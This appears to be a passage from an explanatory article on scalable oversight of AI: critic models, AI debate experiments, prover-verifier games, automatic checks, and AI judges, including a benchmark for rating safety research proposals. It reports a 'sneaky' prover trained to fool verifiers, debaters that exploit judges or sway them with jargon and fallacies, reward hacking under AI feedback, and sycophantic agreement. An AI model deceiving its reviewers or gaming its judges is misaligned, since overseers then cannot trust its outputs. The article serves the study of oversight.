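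CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. People who worked with it wrote fuller critiques than people working alone, and they made fewer false claims than CriticGPT did by itself because they deleted some of its comments. OpenAI could adjust how many problems CriticGPT listed, but longer lists contained both more real bugs and more false ones. The researchers did not know which balance between the two would give the best training data.

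False alarms become a bigger problem as models improve. Suppose a critic flags 80% of faulty answers and 10% of sound ones. If 200 answers in 1,000 are faulty, it flags 160 faulty answers and 80 sound ones. If only 20 are faulty, it flags 16 faulty answers and 98 sound ones. Reviewers who see about six false alarms for every real error may start to ignore all the critic's flags.

In a later post about its automatic code reviewer, OpenAI wrote that CriticGPT had been designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". The newer reviewer can look through a whole code repository and run programs. With these tools, GPT-5.1-Codex found a larger share of real bugs than GPT-5, and a larger share of its comments were correct. Running the code also helps human reviewers, because they can check that a program crashes without having to trust the critic.

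McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases and introduce others, and that a consistent new bias could damage training. They did not train a model on critic-assisted ratings to test whether it improved.

### Two models arguing

A critic's mistakes might be easier to catch if another model has a reason to point them out. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI models argue for different answers and a judge picks one. The hope is that an opponent looking for flaws makes lies harder to defend than the truth.

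In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this on questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, the dataset that Wen and colleagues also used. The debaters could read the story and the judges could not, but a tool marked which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, a setup called consultancy. The adviser argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half.

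| What the judge had | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| A single adviser | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |

The researchers then made the models more persuasive, partly by using best-of-N selection to pick the arguments most likely to convince a judge. AI judges became less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive, but more accurate when debaters were. This is encouraging for training because pressure to win approval made judges more accurate when an opponent could respond.

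The judges in that experiment had a lot to gain from debate because they hadn't read the story. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on more kinds of task. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. Judges also did better with debate than when answering alone if the debaters had a text that the judges lacked, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information.

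*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is much like the judge in consultancy. The comparison is useful, but the experiments assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time. Most chatbots are wrong less often than that on ordinary questions, so the experiments' figures do not estimate how often users make the wrong decision.

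#### Judges who start out wrong

For sycophancy, the important test is whether debate helps a judge who already holds the false belief. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate improved accuracy by 15.2% among people with mainstream views, but by only 4.7% among sceptics, who began with more mistakes to correct.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

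Debate therefore corrected some false beliefs, though more than four in ten judges still chose the wrong answer. Carro and colleagues also write that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their statistical test does not support that claim (p = 1.0). A weighted combination of several judges' votes was more accurate, at 65.3%.

Results for AI judges were mixed. In one set-up, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not statistically significant. When similar AI judges deliberated in a group, correct minorities gave up their answer more often than incorrect minorities corrected theirs. The opposite happened in more varied panels.

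#### Style still matters

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. Both sides had access to the same story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's opinion. On average, these tactics moved judgements 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

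Only 30% of participants correctly identified the side that used such a tactic, and those who did were less likely to choose that side. The researchers kept only tactics that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so unscreened tactics might have less effect. They also told the models to use these tactics, so the experiment doesn't show that models would learn them through training, although a debater with a weak case has an obvious incentive to do so.

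Speaking order had a larger effect. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. A developer can cancel much of this effect by showing each debate to different people in both orders. There is no equally simple correction for jargon or false logic. Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for others, so it may help to ask judges to list the evidence before they decide, though Liu and colleagues have not tested this.

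Recent work has moved from helping judges to training models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model proposes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies, and an AI judge decides. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the ratings. Carro and colleagues describe the work as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary RLAIF. They also cite an experiment in which debate training improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests of several oversight methods. Debate did best in those tests, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger relative to its overseer.

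### Answers that are easier to check

A developer can also train the model to write answers that reviewers can check with less help. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with a game between models in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. Two provers learn to write solutions that the verifier accepts, a "helpful" one whose solutions are correct and a "sneaky" one whose solutions are wrong. The verifier then trains on the new solutions and becomes harder to fool, and the process repeats.

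A reader could check each step of this answer to the Great Wall question: the Wall is a few metres wide and the Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, so from there the Wall looks more than ten thousand times too narrow for the eye to make out. A sneaky answer could use an equally tidy calculation based on the Wall's length, thousands of kilometres, to conclude that astronauts on the Moon should see it easily.

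As training went on, people with limited time became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's. The same process therefore also produced a model that was better at deceiving reviewers. Reviewers benefit only if the developer releases the helpful prover, and telling the two apart requires correct answers during training, a safeguard that Wen and colleagues' experiment lacked.

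Training for clarity can also make a model less accurate, an effect known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this by leaving the solver unchanged and training a second model to translate its solutions into a checkable form. The solutions became easier to follow without losing accuracy, but the researchers have not yet measured whether people catch more errors. The translation must also be faithful, because reviewers could mistake a clear account of reasoning the solver did not use for its actual reasoning.

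### Replacing human ratings

A developer may not need human ratings when a program can check the result. A test suite passes or fails code regardless of how elegant it looks, and a proof checker rejects a proof with a missing step however confidently a model presents it. Even a modest share of correct labels can stop a bias from growing, as the calculation with one pair in six showed.

Automatic checks also miss errors. Liu and colleagues note that an incomplete check may accept work that fails at the intended task. For example, a sorting program that mishandles repeated numbers might pass every test because no test contains one. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Checking the final answer also doesn't correct how the model responds elsewhere. In OLMo 3, agreement with users'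 opinions rose during a training stage that rewarded only verified answers.

Written principles cover more cases, because a developer can write "do not endorse false beliefs" without having a program that detects them. They also let outsiders see what the developer meant to reward. But they usually depend on an AI judge to apply them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that principles favouring supportiveness could themselves encourage inappropriate agreement. A judge may also fail to follow a principle it has been given, as happened in the research-proposal test described below.

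AI judges are fast, cheap and fairly reliable on questions with definite answers. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models that judge whether answers are correct, the best single judge was right 89.55% of the time and the best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time. The panels added almost nothing because the top judges made mostly the same mistakes, and letting the judges debate made them slightly worse. A developer who replaces human raters with a group of similar models still has the problem of shared errors.

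On matters of taste or personal advice, an AI judge may have learned the raters' bias towards agreeable answers, because most such judges are chat models trained on human preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that language models acting as judges chose sycophantic answers much more often than people did.

A judge can enlarge a bias even if it has learned people's preferences perfectly. Suppose it estimates that 60% of people would prefer the answer that endorses the Great Wall myth. If it always picks the answer it estimates most people would prefer, it will pick the endorsing one every time. Suppose small differences between pairs reduce that to 95%. Training on those labels at β = 1 would raise endorsement from 30% to 89%, whereas training on the human ratings would raise it to 39.1%. Using the judge's estimated probability as the label would avoid enlarging the bias but would keep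 the original 60% preference.

AI judges can also filter human ratings, but in Williams and colleagues' simulation, filtering sometimes replaced an obvious fault with a subtler one.

### Work with no quick check

Some judgements have no test, source or proof to settle them. One example is choosing which of two research projects to pursue, because nobody learns how good a proposal was until someone has done the work. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well AI models make this choice for AI safety research.

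Ten safety researchers scored proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Four researchers read each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals where a researcher scored one proposal at least two points out of five above the other and was strongly confident. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time.

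The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. The others all scored within the range expected from guessing, the lowest at about 41%. Even 60% is weak evidence of skill, because with 92 pairs the standard error is about five percentage points, and the best of 19 models guessing at random would typically score about 60%. In Fable 5's favour, its score rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, and it improved by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

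General ability evidently does not guarantee this kind of judgement. Baig and colleagues note that Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

Part of the failure comes from the models' bias toward judging each proposal by how well it answered its question, such as how to anticipate attacks that a safety test had not covered. The instructions told reviewers not to focus on this. When both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' stated justifications were based on how well they answered it. Hiding the question improved the models' accuracy on those pairs by 17 percentage points, though there were only 18 pairs. Changing the order of the proposals also changed some models' estimates by up to 25 points.

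The human labels are an imperfect standard too. Before discussion, researchers agreed only 53% of the time, and the 77% applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because the choice seemed clear. The labels also record researchers' preferences, so a model that disagreed might occasionally be right. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable 5 could not search the web. More effort might improve both scores.

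These results are a poor basis for letting models decide which safety research to fund or reward. Using many models wouldn't help much if they shared the same bias. Training a model on their verdicts could also teach it to write proposals that answer the question neatly, whether or not the research would work.

AI-written proposals may already look more promising than they are. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared them with published human papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success, so a reviewer swayed by polish would tend to overrate them.

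Models could still take over the parts of such reviews that someone can check. Baig and colleagues analysed the researchers' discussions and traced about a third of the disagreements to misreadings, confusing text or ignorance of earlier work. A model could point to the misread sentence or find the earlier paper, and the researcher could confirm it in a minute. Another 23% of disagreements came from different expectations, such as whether a technique would work, and 21% from different views of what makes a proposal valuable. Experiments may eventually settle the disagreements about expectations, but those about value depend on what people want from the research, so a person would still need to endorse a model's verdict on them.
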